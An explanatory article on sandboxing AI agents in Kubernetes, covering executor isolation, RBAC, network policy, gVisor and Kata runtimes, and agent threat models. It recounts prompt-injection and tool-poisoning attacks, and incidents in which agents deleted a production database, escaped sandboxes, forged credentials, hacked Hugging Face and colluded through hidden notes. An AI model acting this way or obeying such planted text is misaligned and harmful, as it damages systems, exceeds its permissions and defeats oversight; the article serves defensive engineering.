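# Isolating AI agents in Kubernetes: sandboxes, narrow permissions, authenticated calls and tamper-evident logs

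## How Kubernetes runs an agent

Kubernetes is open-source software for running programs across a group of machines. It runs each program in a container, which holds the program and the files it needs and isolates them from other containers, and it starts a replacement when one fails. Operators first used Kubernetes mainly for websites and other online services, and now also use it for AI agents. An agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. Often the action is to run code that the model has just written and no person has read. Kubernetes and related software can isolate that code, limit what it may do and reach, check who makes each call, and keep a record that nobody can alter without detection. Most of these controls are older than agents, but adapting them to agents is recent work that is still changing quickly.

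### One task from start to finish

Google's *Deploying Secure AI Agents on GKE*, a tutorial for the company's hosted version of Kubernetes, builds an agent called SpreadsheetAnalyst. The user pastes in an inventory of five products, each with a quantity and a list price, and asks for the total value of the stock.

The program that receives this request passes it to a model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, along with standing instructions and the description of one tool, a function that takes a complete Python script and runs it. The model answers with a script that multiplies each quantity by its price and adds up the results. A model only outputs text, so it cannot run the script itself. The program takes the script from the answer, obtains an executor (the container or virtual machine in which an agent's code runs) and sends the script there. For this inventory, the script prints 25,625. The program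 returns that number to the model, which writes a sentence or two for the user. If the script had crashed, the program would have returned the error message instead, and the model could have tried again.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) defines the agent loop: the agent gets a goal, selects a tool and its arguments, observes the result, and repeats until it decides that it has met the goal. This loop matters for security because the model picks tools and arguments while the task is running, so nobody can list its actions beforehand. Every result also joins the text from which the model picks its next action, so a sentence planted in a file can redirect the agent (prompt injection).

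The data doesn't have to pass through the prompt. In Kubernetes' *AI Analytics with agent-sandbox*, the user asks for a bar chart of purchases by location and names a file of shopping records that is already in the executor's file system. The model needs to see only the file's path and some column names. The script draws the chart and prints the image as a long string of characters, and the tool's code extracts the string from the output and displays the image.

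### Four parts, and why they sit apart

The inventory task has three parts: the model, the program that calls it, and the executor. Larger agents also have a tool server, a program that offers tools such as a database query or a log search. It usually does so through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for discovering and calling tools. Anthropic uses the term "harness" for the program that calls the model, while other writers use "orchestrator" or "scaffold".

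These parts can all run in one container, and Anthropic at first kept the calling program (the harness), the executor and the session log together that way. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that this let the agent edit files directly and left no interfaces between services to design. But when a container failed, the session was lost. A bug in the harness, a lost network packet and a dead container all looked the same from outside, and to tell them apart an engineer had to open a shell in a container that often held a customer's data. Worse, the model's code ran next to the agent's credentials, so an attacker could obtain them just by getting the model to read its environment.

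Anthropic then moved the harness out. The harness now calls the executor like any other tool, sending a name and an input and getting back a string. If the executor dies, the harness reports a failed tool call to the model, which can ask for a new executor. Sessions also no longer wait for a container they might never use, and the median delay before the first word of a response fell by roughly 60%. Anthropic gives no figure for the security benefit, but the argument for it is fairly strong, since code cannot steal credentials that it has no way to reach.

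The UK AI Security Institute arrived at the same layout for testing dangerous capabilities. In *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, the testing program, Inspect, stays outside the sandbox and sends commands into it. A sandbox is an executor confined so that code inside it can affect little outside it. One of the toolkit's plugins does this on Kubernetes. The institute warns that, even with this split, an agent inside the sandbox might one day use injection attacks to try to reach Inspect's own code. Inspect has to read text from the sandbox for the loop to work, and hostile text could exploit a bug in Inspect.

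*Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026), a study of performance rather than security, makes the same distinction between "orchestration" containers and "tool" containers. The two are easy to separate because little passes between them, mostly short pieces of text. That text still has to be passed carefully. Google's tutorial puts the model's script between double quotes on a command line, which is presumably why it tells the model not to use double quotes for strings. Kubernetes' *Using Agent Sandbox as a Tool in Agent Development Kit (ADK)* avoids the problem by saving the script to a file and running the file.

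On Kubernetes, keeping the parts separate means giving them separate pods. A pod is the smallest unit that Kubernetes runs and consists of one or more containers that share a network address. According to Kubernetes' *Pods*, containers in one pod can also share storage and reach each other as if they were on the same machine, while containers in different pods have different addresses and normally communicate over the network. An operator assigns an identity and a type of confinement to the pod as a whole. An executor that shared a pod with its calling program would therefore share that program's address and run under its identity. SpreadsheetAnalyst runs the calling program in one pod and the executor in another. The model is outside both pods and is accessed through Google's model service.

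### What Kubernetes does to create the executor

The calling program submits a description of the executor it needs, and other components provide one. In this approach, called declarative configuration, a user specifies the desired state and software brings it about. The Kubernetes documentation calls each such description, or object, a "record of intent". Most objects have a *spec*, which describes what should exist, and a *status*, which describes what does exist. If the spec sets the number of copies of a program at three and one stops running, the status no longer matches the spec, and Kubernetes starts another copy.

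A controller is a continuous loop that compares the desired state with the current one and works to remove any difference. Kubernetes' *Controllers* likens it to a thermostat, which turns the heating on or off until the room reaches the temperature a person has set.

For an executor with no ready-made pod waiting, the sequence runs like this:

1. The calling program asks the API server to create an object that describes the executor. The API server is the component through which every change to the cluster's configuration passes, and the cluster is the whole installation: a control plane, which manages, and one or more nodes, the physical or virtual machines on which pods run.
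2. The API server establishes who is asking. The calling program's pod runs under a service account, the identity that Kubernetes gives to a program rather than a person, and presents a credential for it. In Google's tutorial the account may create, read and delete requests for sandboxes, and may do so in one namespace only.
3. If the account has permission, the API server stores the object in the cluster's database. At this point nothing new is running.
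4. A controller that watches for objects of this type finds one with no pod to match, and asks the API server for a pod. It copies the details from a template: which container image to use, how to confine it, and how much to reserve (a quarter of a processor core and 512 MiB of memory, in the tutorial).
5. The scheduler, another part of the control plane, assigns the pod to a node. On that node an agent of a humbler sort, the kubelet, sees to it that the container runtime starts the container.
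6. A small server inside the container waits for commands. In the pattern that Kubernetes' *Code Execution* describes, it runs each command and returns the output, any error text and the exit code. When the calling program has finished, it deletes its request, and the executor goes too.

The object in the first step is a custom resource, a type added to the cluster rather than built into Kubernetes. This type comes from Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes subproject for creating executors of this kind. Kubernetes' *Custom Resources* explains that a custom resource on its own only stores data. The cluster also needs a matching controller to turn the stored description into something that runs.

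Namespaces are named divisions of a cluster that keep names from colliding. Kubernetes' *Share a Cluster with Namespaces* also describes them as a way to attach permissions and policies to one part of a cluster. The tutorial puts everything in the default namespace that every cluster starts with. Podala Narasimha puts the agents, gateway, tool servers and sandboxes in separate namespaces, so that the strictest rules can apply only to the sandboxes.

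Kubernetes applies declarative configuration as written, even if its author meant something else. In Google's tutorial, for example, the executors carry the label `python-sandbox-example`, but the network policy meant to restrict them applies to pods with the label `python-sandbox`. Labels have to match exactly, so the policy as printed applies to none of the executors. The policy is still a valid object, so the API server should accept it.

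### How agents differ from web services

The standard way to run a web service on Kubernetes is a Deployment, an object that keeps a set number of identical pods running. Kubernetes' *Workloads* recommends it for stateless applications, where any pod can replace any other. If one pod fails, another handles the next request.

Another pod can't take over from an executor halfway through a task, because the executor holds the session's files, installed packages and partial results. An operator could give each agent its own StatefulSet, the Kubernetes object for programs that keep state, with its own network name and storage. In its blog post announcing Agent Sandbox, the Kubernetes project says this is possible but becomes "an operational nightmare" at scale.

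Executors also spend most of their time waiting for the model. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) measured them across several agents and workloads and found the processor idle for more than 80% of the time and memory for more than 50%. During tool calls, both figures dropped below 20%. An operator who reserves enough for the peaks therefore pays for capacity that is idle most of the time. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) reports the same sparse processor use in the sandboxes that DeepSeek uses to train agents, and says that requests for new sandboxes arrive in large bursts. Google's *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* (2025), which announced Agent Sandbox, describes customers who need tens of thousands of sandboxes at once.

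These numbers matter for security as well as cost, because the obvious way to stop paying for idle machines is to pack many executors onto each one. *AgentCgroup* (2026) notes that cloud providers already host many agents on shared infrastructure. Strong isolation between different customers' executors is then very important. Suspending idle executors would also help, but *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure* found that doing so aggressively does not save money with current pricing and current methods of saving state.

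The last difference is whether all the code can be reviewed before deployment. A team can review and test a web service before deploying it, and the container then runs what the team approved. An operator can review an executor's container image in the same way, but not the script that will run in it, because that script has not been written yet.

### Running in a cluster and running the cluster

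SpreadsheetAnalyst runs in a cluster to do its work. Other agents work on the cluster itself, reading its logs, diagnosing faults and changing what is running. Podala Narasimha distinguishes agents that operate *within* Kubernetes, as workloads, from agents that operate *on* it, as operators, and an agent can be both.

Podala Narasimha's example of the second is an alert about rising errors in a shop's checkout service. The agent reads the logs through a tool server and proposes a restart. The request goes to an agent gateway, a proxy that authenticates, authorises and logs the agent's calls. The gateway holds the request until an engineer approves that exact call, and a tool server then carries it out. The agent's own pod has no network route to the API server, and the tool server holds the permission to restart anything. This is a proposed design, and he reports no measurements of how well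 it works.

A bad script from SpreadsheetAnalyst can damage the cluster only if it escapes its executor or can access something valuable from inside it. But an agent that administers a cluster can take the checkout service offline with a single permitted call, which no sandbox would prevent.

The two overlap. SpreadsheetAnalyst's calling program can create sandboxes, and the tutorial's rules also let it create ordinary pods, which is a modest administrative power. The model cannot use that power because its only tool accepts a script, but someone who took over the calling program could.

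An operator of either kind of agent has four questions to answer: what the executor can touch, what it may do, who is calling, and what record the agent leaves. Google's tutorial mostly addresses the first, with a hardened container runtime and the network policy with the wrong label. On the second, its template lacks a line that Google Cloud's newer *Isolate AI code execution with Agent Sandbox* marks as required, which stops Kubernetes from automatically placing service account credentials in the executor. The tutorial also publishes the agent's web page at an external address over unencrypted HTTP, without setting up a login to identify callers. It does not discuss what record the agent leaves.

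## What the isolation is meant to defend against

Whether a sandbox is strong enough depends on what it has to withstand. Security engineers describe this in a threat model, which identifies the assets (what is worth protecting), the adversary (who or what might harm them, and with which abilities) and the trusted parts (what the defender assumes will work correctly). For SpreadsheetAnalyst, the assets include the node that runs the script and the other programs on that node. The adversary could be a supplier who slips an instruction into the inventory. The trusted parts include the software that confines the executor.

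Podala Narasimha gives a fuller model for agents that operate on a cluster. The five assets to protect are the cluster's workloads and configuration, the credentials that the agent or its tools can reach, confidential data that the tools can reveal, the agent's memory, and the audit trail. Memory needs protection because some agents carry notes from one session to the next, so a planted instruction can keep influencing the agent long after the agent first read it.

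He then lists five capabilities. Someone may control text that the agent reads, run or take over a tool server, influence the code that the agent writes, or use the agent to get around the limits on their own account. The fifth, "benign failure", involves no adversary and covers the model making a mistake or getting stuck in a loop. In his threat model, hostile code results from planted text or a bad tool server, so the list contains four separate sources of harm.

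### Where the harm comes from

In prompt injection, text that reaches the model changes its behaviour in a way the developer did not intend. The user can type such text, but for agents the more troublesome kind is in content that the agent looks up. Podala Narasimha gives the example of an attacker who controls one program in a shop's cluster and makes it log an instruction for any reader to free capacity by scaling the checkout service to zero. The attacker has no rights over that service, but the agent does, and if the model follows the instruction, the agent shuts the service down with its own credentials.

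*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) recounts a case from a two-week test in which Shapira and colleagues attacked live agents. Someone persuaded an agent they did not own to help write a "constitution". The agent's memory linked to the online document that held it, which outsiders could edit. Instructions disguised as holidays later appeared in the document, and the agent then tried to shut down other agents, remove users from a chat server and send unauthorised emails.

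An attacker can also run a malicious tool server. Under MCP, each server describes its tools in ordinary language, and the model reads the descriptions to decide which tool to call. Tool poisoning hides instructions in those descriptions, in a tool's input specification, or in its results. A server can also behave well until an operator approves it and then change its descriptions (a "rug pull"), or offer a tool whose name is easy to confuse with another server's ("shadowing"). Unlike someone who writes a log line, the attacker receives every argument the agent sends to the server, so they can use a poisoned description to request a secret and collect it in the next call.

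A sandbox around the executor doesn't help much if the tool server runs outside it. According to Docker's *Security model*, MCP servers that a user starts locally run outside Docker's sandbox, with the permissions of the host machine.

A user may be able to exceed their rights by openly asking an agent, which often holds broader permissions than they do and may use them for whoever asks. This is known as the confused deputy problem. In Shapira and colleagues' test, agents ran file commands for any non-owner who asked and disclosed 124 email records to someone with no right to them. Maiti's explanation is that the agents had no consistent representation of whom they served and tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently or most recently.

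An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. In summer 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a production database during a code freeze, a period when nobody should change anything. In *The Untrusted Tenant*, kenhuangus points out that this required only autonomy and access, with no exploit or injection.

A more serious case came in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an internal test of its models' hacking ability. The models ran in sandboxes without internet access, but they got out through a shared service that supplied software packages and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for answers to tasks they could not solve, and no one had directed them to do this. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government security agency, stresses that OpenAI had deliberately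 left off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity.

Podala Narasimha uses "benign failure" for cases like an agent that keeps restarting a service when the real fault is in a database. He considers such loops the most likely harm in practice. A cap on restarts stops them. OpenAI's agents were not stuck in this way, so the term describes their behavior badly. No attacker was directing them, but they searched for weaknesses as an attacker would. One noted in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", and then that the goal was a solution.

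The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, argues for modeling an agent as an insider threat because it already has access to secrets and code. In the group's example, a simulated user asked a model to escape a container and send a message. The model did both, then posted details of its exploit on public websites without being asked.

### How the published lists compare

Podala Narasimha sorts the threats into ten classes. He aligned them with a list that Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, introduced for the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes rankings of security risks. Grouped by the main control that each class calls for, the two lists line up like this:

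| Main control | Threat class | Example on Kubernetes | Nearest OWASP entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confining the executor | Untrusted code and escape | A script attacks the node's kernel or reads a credential left in its container | Unexpected Code Execution |
| Network limits | Exfiltration | The agent sends secrets or logs to an outside address | None |
| Identity and permissions | Confused deputy | The agent uses its own broad rights instead of the user's | Identity & Privilege Abuse |
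| Identity and permissions | Spoofing between agents | A rogue agent poses as a trusted one | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication |
| Checks on each call | Goal hijack | A log line tells the agent to delete a workload | Agent Goal Hijack |
| Checks on each call | Tool misuse | The agent asks a legitimate tool for zero copies of a production service | Tool Misuse |
| Checks on each call | Tool supply chain | A server changes a tool's description after approval | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities |
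| Control of memory | Memory poisoning | Planted text enters long-term memory | Memory & Context Poisoning |
| Budgets and rate limits | Runaway action | A repair loop restarts a service again and again | Cascading Failures |
| Records | Untraceable action | Nobody can link a change to a requester, a prompt and an approval | None |

Podala Narasimha's table of threats and controls shows that most classes of threat need more than one control. Two entries in the OWASP list have no match among his classes. In Human-Agent Trust Exploitation, an agent's confident, polished explanation leads a person to approve something harmful. Rogue Agents covers misalignment, concealment and self-directed action, with the Replit deletion as the example.

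Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite a named incident for six of the ten entries. They cite none for insecure communication between agents, but OpenAI's agents have since acted on unverified messages from one another, which comes close to being an example.

The UK AI Security Institute's sandboxing protocol classifies isolation, rather than threats, along three axes: tooling, host and network. Tooling covers which tools a model can use and whether it can run code. Host covers escape from the sandbox to the machine underneath. Network covers contact with other systems, including the internet. The right setting on each axis depends on the test. Drawing a bar chart might call for strict host isolation and no network access, while web research needs network access.

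When the institute released its toolkit in August 2025, it was mainly worried that agents would damage infrastructure by accident, though it was increasingly running tests in which an agent tried to escape on purpose. None of the axes covers who is calling or what record remains. Those omissions are reasonable in a laboratory where the testers are the only users, but they mean the axes don't account for the non-owners that Shapira and colleagues describe.

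The Agent Sandbox project describes its trust boundaries in a separate threat model. According to Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox*, the project only manages sandboxes and relies on a runtime for isolation. Examples are gVisor, which puts a second kernel between the container and the node, and Kata Containers, which uses a small virtual machine. The intended uses include untrusted code from language models and clusters shared by several customers or teams.

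The project's guides also deal with mistakes by operators. One policy rejects any sandbox whose description does not select gVisor. Another, in Kubernetes' *Protecting Agentic Sandboxes with OPA Gatekeeper*, stops anyone from granting new permissions to a service account that a sandbox is using. New permissions can make a sandbox dangerous even if the code inside it does not change.

Maiti describes a similar problem, configuration drift. He managed nine agents at a healthcare company and found inconsistent security controls across their machines. If an operator hardens one agent but misses another, an attacker can target the weaker one. The mislabelled network policy in Google's tutorial is another example of drift. Maiti counts drift as one of six threat domains, along with exposed credentials, abuse of command execution, network exfiltration, prompt injection and database access.

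### Why the model is not a security boundary

A security boundary is a place where a system enforces a rule regardless of what the party on the other side wants. Podala Narasimha argues that nobody should treat a model as one. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Agents read content that untrusted people can write.
2. Models do not reliably separate instructions from data.
3. Defences at the level of the model, such as safety training, a system prompt or a filter on its inputs, lower the risk without removing it.
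4. Controls must therefore hold even if an adversary fully controls the agent.

Some agents read much more untrusted content than others. SpreadsheetAnalyst reads one user's table and the output of its own script, while an agent that diagnoses faults reads logs that any program in the cluster can write to. An operator can reduce this exposure, but the OpenAI incident suggests that eliminating it is hard. Most of the agents in that incident were supposed to work alone, with no channel between them, but they made one by leaving notes in the package service. Each could then read text that others had written.

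Instructions and data both reach the model as tokens in a single context window, and Maiti concludes that prompt injection is a structural feature of these systems that no patch will fix. Models do tell the two apart much of the time, and agents would be useless if they didn't, so he goes too far in calling them "fundamentally indistinguishable", but his conclusion holds even if models fail only sometimes.

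One of OpenAI's agents had stopped short of running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on a message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. Other agents read the same board and refused to take part.

In a test OpenAI built after the incident, the models' propensity to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used ChatGPT's production system prompt and harness, which are changes outside the sandbox. But the test measured what models do unprompted, so it provides little evidence of how well they resist a person trying to mislead them.

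The 2026 evidence on prompt injection is weaker. Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reports that practitioners put it first in OWASP's August 2026 ranking of language model risks, for the third year running. Ranked by incident count, it would not have made the top ten. OWASP attributes this to teams working hard to prevent injection, so that few clean cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if practitioners overrated the danger.

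Simple arithmetic supports the premise better than the ranking does. Suppose better defences cut the failure rate from one session in 100 to one in 10,000. A platform that runs 10,000 sessions a day would still expect about one failure a day. An attacker can also keep rewording the planted text until something works.

If some risk remains, the system needs another layer of defence, but it doesn't follow that every control has to assume the worst case. Making that assumption is a design choice, and Podala Narasimha presents it as one: "we grant the attacker the agent."

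This choice means that nobody has to estimate how often a particular model fails, and the controls stay valid when an operator swaps the model for another. The controls also work when there is no attacker, because a network rule applies to a connection whatever the reason for it. Coker reports that OWASP similarly advises assuming that someone will eventually get past the model's instructions, and limiting what the model may do and what its outputs may reach. *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Trent, 2026) summarises May 2026 guidance from the Five Eyes governments, which also tells organisations to assume unexpected behaviour until evaluation methods mature.

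Isolation hinders some agents more than others. Blocking the network by default breaks tools that fetch documentation, and waiting for approval slows repairs. These restrictions barely affect an agent that only draws charts in an empty sandbox, but they hinder one that repairs a live cluster much more, though that agent could also do much more damage.

CaMeL, a design from 2025, offers strong guarantees against injection. It splits the agent into a planner, which chooses the actions and never sees raw untrusted content, and a reader, which sees that content but cannot act. A planted sentence can then change a value, such as a name or a number, but not which action comes next. The guarantees come from an interpreter, ordinary software that tracks where each value came from, so CaMeL supports the case for putting the boundary outside the model. Podala Narasimha adapts the idea to Kubernetes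 by placing the reader and the planner in separate pods with separate identities.

### The Rule of Two

Assuming that an adversary controls the agent still leaves open what to take away from it. In June 2025 the programmer Simon Willison described a "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and external communication. Meta later turned this into the Agents Rule of Two, which Podala Narasimha adopts. Serious harm from an injection typically needs three properties in the same session:

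- the agent takes in untrusted input;
- it has access to sensitive data or privileged actions;
- it can communicate externally or change state.

Under the rule, a session may have any two of these properties. If it needs all three, a person has to approve its actions. Kubernetes suits the rule because an operator can remove each property with a different control. Limits on tools block sources of untrusted content, RBAC and careful placement of secrets remove sensitive access, and egress policy prevents external communication.

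The agent that handles the checkout alert has all three. It reads logs that other programs write, it can ask for a privileged action, and a restart changes the state of the cluster, so the rule requires the engineer's approval. In Podala Narasimha's example of a poisoned tool server, the server supplies both the untrusted input and a possible way to send data out. The attack fails because the agent lacks sensitive access. No tool returns secrets, and the agent has no permission to read them.

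The rule has two weaknesses. It was designed for prompt injection, so it offers little protection against an agent that goes wrong without any untrusted input. Replit's agent needed only access and the ability to change state to do damage, and the rule would have allowed that combination. The properties are also easy to miscount. OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet access, so they seemed to lack external communication, but they could reach the package service, which could reach the internet. An operator has to count what the agent can do through other services as well as what it can do directly.

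### Harm within the rules

Even a perfect set of controls can still permit a bad action, such as restarting the checkout service at the busiest hour of the year. Podala Narasimha concedes that policy can forbid arguments already known to be harmful, but cannot judge whether a permitted action is wise. A hijacked agent can also write a misleading summary or propose a change with a subtle fault. On this view, the model's behaviour still matters a great deal, and OpenAI's hundredfold reduction is good evidence for that.

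Podala Narasimha replies that infrastructure limits the damage, while people make the judgement. The agent can propose a change for someone to review, merge and if necessary reverse, or it can wait for approval of one exact call. Both depend on the reviewer. People tire of approving requests, and OWASP's entry on trust exploitation describes agents that persuade them to make the wrong decision. Podala Narasimha doesn't cover the safety of what models tell humans, although the engineer in his design sees the agent's rationale before approving. The engineer also sees the exact arguments and a dry run of the change, which are harder for a model to misrepresent.

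The reply only partly succeeds, but the objection does not defeat the original argument either. Saying that the model is not a security boundary means that nobody should rely on it for a guarantee. Among permitted actions, the model's judgement may still be most of the defence. In practice, organisations ask for both. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends strong alignment together with minimal permissions and isolation, and OpenAI responded to its incident with more isolated sandboxes and more alignment training.

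### What the defender takes on trust

Podala Narasimha does not trust the model, the agent's process, anything the agent has read, the code it generates, or tool descriptions from servers outside an approved registry. He trusts the Kubernetes control plane, the policy engines that allow or deny requests, the gateway, and the identity provider that authenticates callers. He trusts the node's kernel and container runtime only as far as the chosen form of isolation allows.

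If one of these fails, it takes other defences with it:

- Whoever controls the control plane can rewrite the permissions, admission policies and network policies of the whole cluster.
- Whoever controls a node can reach the other pods on it, along with their credentials.
- A compromised policy engine can approve any call.
- A compromised identity provider can issue genuine-looking credentials in anyone's name, so later checks admit the wrong caller and the log records the wrong one.

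Several of these assumptions failed in July 2026. OpenAI reports that the agents gained administrator access to one of its Kubernetes clusters, and administrator-equivalent or host-level access to several of Hugging Face's. They also obtained the package service's signing key and used it to forge administrator credentials. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand, but the package service had unknown vulnerabilities. Any service that an executor can reach belongs on the list of trusted parts if it can reach systems that the executor can't.

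Operators sometimes put a model on that list too. At Maiti's company, an AI agent audits the other agents for exposed credentials, and its network policy lets it contact every machine in the fleet. Maiti restricts it, but an attacker who hijacked it would start from a much better position than one who hijacked any of the agents it checks.

Whoever sets up the cluster decides how far to trust the node. Kubernetes describes the depth of isolation in Agent Sandbox as "a deployment choice", and the software works with standard containers, gVisor and Kata. Standard containers share the node's kernel, so code that escapes from one reaches the kernel that runs the others.

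## The boundary between a sandbox and the machine it runs on

An isolation boundary is everything an attacker inside a sandbox must defeat to get out. Two executors can run a script identically but have very different boundaries. An attacker may be able to escape one through a single flaw in the node's kernel, while escaping the other may require a flaw in a separate kernel and then another in the software around it.

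The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls the disk, the memory and the network hardware. Other programs can't use these directly, so they send requests, known as system calls, to the kernel. Linux has more than 300 different system calls, and the code behind any of them may contain a flaw that lets the caller take over the machine.

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) classifies sandboxes by where the boundary lies. An ordinary container shares the host's kernel, while Kata Containers gives each workload its own kernel inside a virtual machine. gVisor doesn't fit neatly into either class because it provides a separate kernel without needing a virtual machine.

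### How each sandbox opens a file

Suppose the agent that draws bar charts runs a script that opens its file of shopping records. In an ordinary container, the system call goes straight to the node's kernel, which can apply four kinds of restriction:

- Seccomp filters which system calls the script may make.
- Linux namespaces determine what the script can see, so the kernel looks for the file in the container's own view of the file system.
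- Capabilities split the administrator's powers into separate permissions, such as the power to override file permissions. An ordinary container normally has only a few.
- Control groups (cgroups) cap the memory and processor time that the container uses.

If the call passes, the kernel opens the file and returns a file descriptor, a number that the script uses to read it. The same kernel serves the script and enforces all four restrictions on it, so a flaw in any kernel code that the script can still reach may undo them all. gVisor's introduction for security researchers describes such a workload as "only one system call away from host compromise".

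A tighter seccomp filter leaves less kernel code to attack, but someone has to know which system calls the program needs. That is feasible for a web server, but nobody knows which calls an executor's next script will make, so its filter has to allow most of those that ordinary software uses.

gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel in between. This kernel, the Sentry, runs as an ordinary process on the node. It reimplements Linux in Go, a language that prevents most memory errors. When the script opens the file:

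1. gVisor intercepts the system call and hands it to the Sentry, so the node's kernel never carries it out.
2. The Sentry works out which file the path refers to. If the file is on the node, the Sentry asks a helper process, the Gofer, to open it.
3. The Gofer opens the file, provided that the sandbox's configuration exposes it, and passes a descriptor back to the Sentry.
4. The Sentry gives the script a descriptor of its own. When the script reads from it, the Sentry reads the real file and passes on the contents.

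In a faster mode called directfs, the Sentry opens files itself. Many other calls need nothing from the node. For example, the Sentry looks up the script's process ID in its own table. When the Sentry needs the node's kernel, it makes a new call instead of forwarding the script's. Seccomp, Linux namespaces and reduced capabilities limit which calls it can make. An attacker therefore has to take over the Sentry and then find a flaw in the node's kernel that those few calls can reach. gVisor's *Security Model* argues that the two kernels are unlikely to have the same flaw, because the Sentry has its own implementation of every call.

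Kata Containers runs each pod in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. The script's call goes to this guest kernel, which opens the file. If the contents are not yet in the guest's memory, the guest kernel requests them from what looks like a disk or a shared folder. On the node, a virtual machine monitor or one of its helper programs receives the request and reads the data. To escape the microVM, an attacker usually has to take control of the guest kernel and then exploit a flaw in the monitor, its helpers or the virtualisation code in the node's kernel.

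### Choosing a runtime with RuntimeClass

Kubernetes lets an operator choose a container runtime for each pod through a setting called RuntimeClass. According to *KEP-585*, the Kubernetes proposal that introduced the setting, the main reason for adding it was to support sandboxes, and the Kata and gVisor projects were both looking to integrate with Kubernetes at the time.

An administrator must first install gVisor or Kata on the node and add a handler entry to the configuration of the node's container runtime. The administrator then creates a RuntimeClass object that links a name to that handler. A pod selects the RuntimeClass with one line, such as `runtimeClassName: gvisor` in Agent Sandbox's *gVisor Isolation*. Kaiser (2025), in *Open Collaboration for Secure AI Workloads*, says that the Agent Sandbox team planned from the beginning to support several such backends and picked gVisor and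 Kata for their popularity and strong communities.

Misspelling the runtime class in an executor's pod specification is safer than leaving it out. Kubernetes' *Runtime Class* explains that a pod fails if it names a class that does not exist or that the node cannot run. If the pod names no class, the node uses its default runtime, which usually runs ordinary containers, so the executor starts with a weaker boundary and no error message. The Agent Sandbox project's policy requiring gVisor catches this omission.

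A RuntimeClass can also contain scheduling rules that restrict its pods to nodes with a particular label. Without such rules, Kubernetes treats every node as supporting the class. Another field declares the extra memory and processor time that the runtime needs, so that the scheduler can leave room for it.

The Agent Sandbox guide checks the result by printing the pod's `runtimeClassName`. This confirms which runtime class is set in the pod's spec, but the name only points to a handler. A more direct test is to read the kernel log from inside the sandbox. Under gVisor, the log begins with "Starting gVisor..." and continues with made-up, humorous start-up messages such as "Committing treasure map to memory..."

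### What the stronger boundaries cost

Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* compares gVisor with microVMs that combine Kata Containers and a monitor called Cloud Hypervisor. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) measured how five sandbox products interact with the machine underneath. They did not test Kata, but one of the products uses Cloud Hypervisor. The table draws on both sources, and its system-call counts come from Andronchik and Lokhmakov.

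| | Ordinary container | gVisor | Kata microVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel that answers the script | The node's | The Sentry | A Linux kernel in the virtual machine |
| Kinds of system call made to the node in one test | 62 | 41 | 8 (Cloud Hypervisor without Kata) |
| Hardware | Any Linux node | Most processors, with no virtualisation needed | Virtualisation support |
| Compatibility | Full | Most Linux system calls | Full |
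| GPUs on Google's service | Yes | Some models | No |
| Start-up | Baseline | Under 200 milliseconds | About one to two seconds |
| Extra resources per pod | Baseline | Small, and varies with use | 130 MiB of memory and a quarter of a processor core |

**Host code exposed.** For the test in the table, Andronchik and Lokhmakov loaded two common Python data libraries 100 times in each product and recorded the system calls that reached the node. These counts cover only one workload, and an attacker would try other calls, so the system call filters are a better guide to what an attacker could use. The filter on Firecracker, another virtual machine monitor, allows 55 calls and gVisor's allows 84, while Docker's default profile for ordinary containers allows 361 without conditions. The ordinary container in the test had no filter because Daytona, the product that ran it, starts its containers in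 privileged mode. The container's results are therefore worse than those of a carefully configured one.

An earlier method, SecQuant, weighted system calls by their use in known exploits. According to *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026), a survey of cloud security, secure runtimes scored 4.2 to 7.5 times better than default ones on this measure. Neither approach counts the bugs in the code an attacker can still reach. Andronchik and Lokhmakov point out that a small surface limits the amount of this code but not the number of bugs in it.

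They also checked 28 places where a sandbox might reveal details of its host. The ordinary container revealed details in ten of them, including the serial numbers of the disks. gVisor did so in two, Cloud Hypervisor in one and Firecracker in none. Such details don't let an attacker out of the sandbox, but an attacker can use them to learn which patches the machine lacks.

**Hardware.** Most cloud nodes are themselves virtual machines, so running a microVM on one requires nested virtualisation, which only some machine types support. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026) say in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* that microVMs must run on bare-metal hosts, which is one reason they chose gVisor. Google's service is a counterexample, though gVisor may still cost less.

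GPU support matters less for executors than for models, which usually run elsewhere. For executors that do train or run models, Google Cloud supports GPUs under gVisor but not in its microVMs. It warns that gVisor does not protect against every flaw in Nvidia's drivers.

Because the Sentry reimplements Linux, some programs may behave differently under gVisor or not run at all. To test this, Tan and his colleagues ran 74,379 cases from ten sets of coding tasks under both gVisor and runc, the standard program for starting ordinary containers. At first, 85.18% of cases passed under gVisor and 86.78% under runc. After the engineers fixed the problems they found, the pass rate under gVisor rose to 86.91%.

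The comparison needs a baseline because about 13% failed under runc, and a team testing only gVisor could have blamed it for broken tests. The average hides some remaining differences. In Terminal-Bench 2, where agents work at a command line, runc passed all 89 tasks and gVisor still failed two. Some problems don't show up as failed tests, such as a gVisor bug that made an idle terminal program use 96.6% of a processor core.

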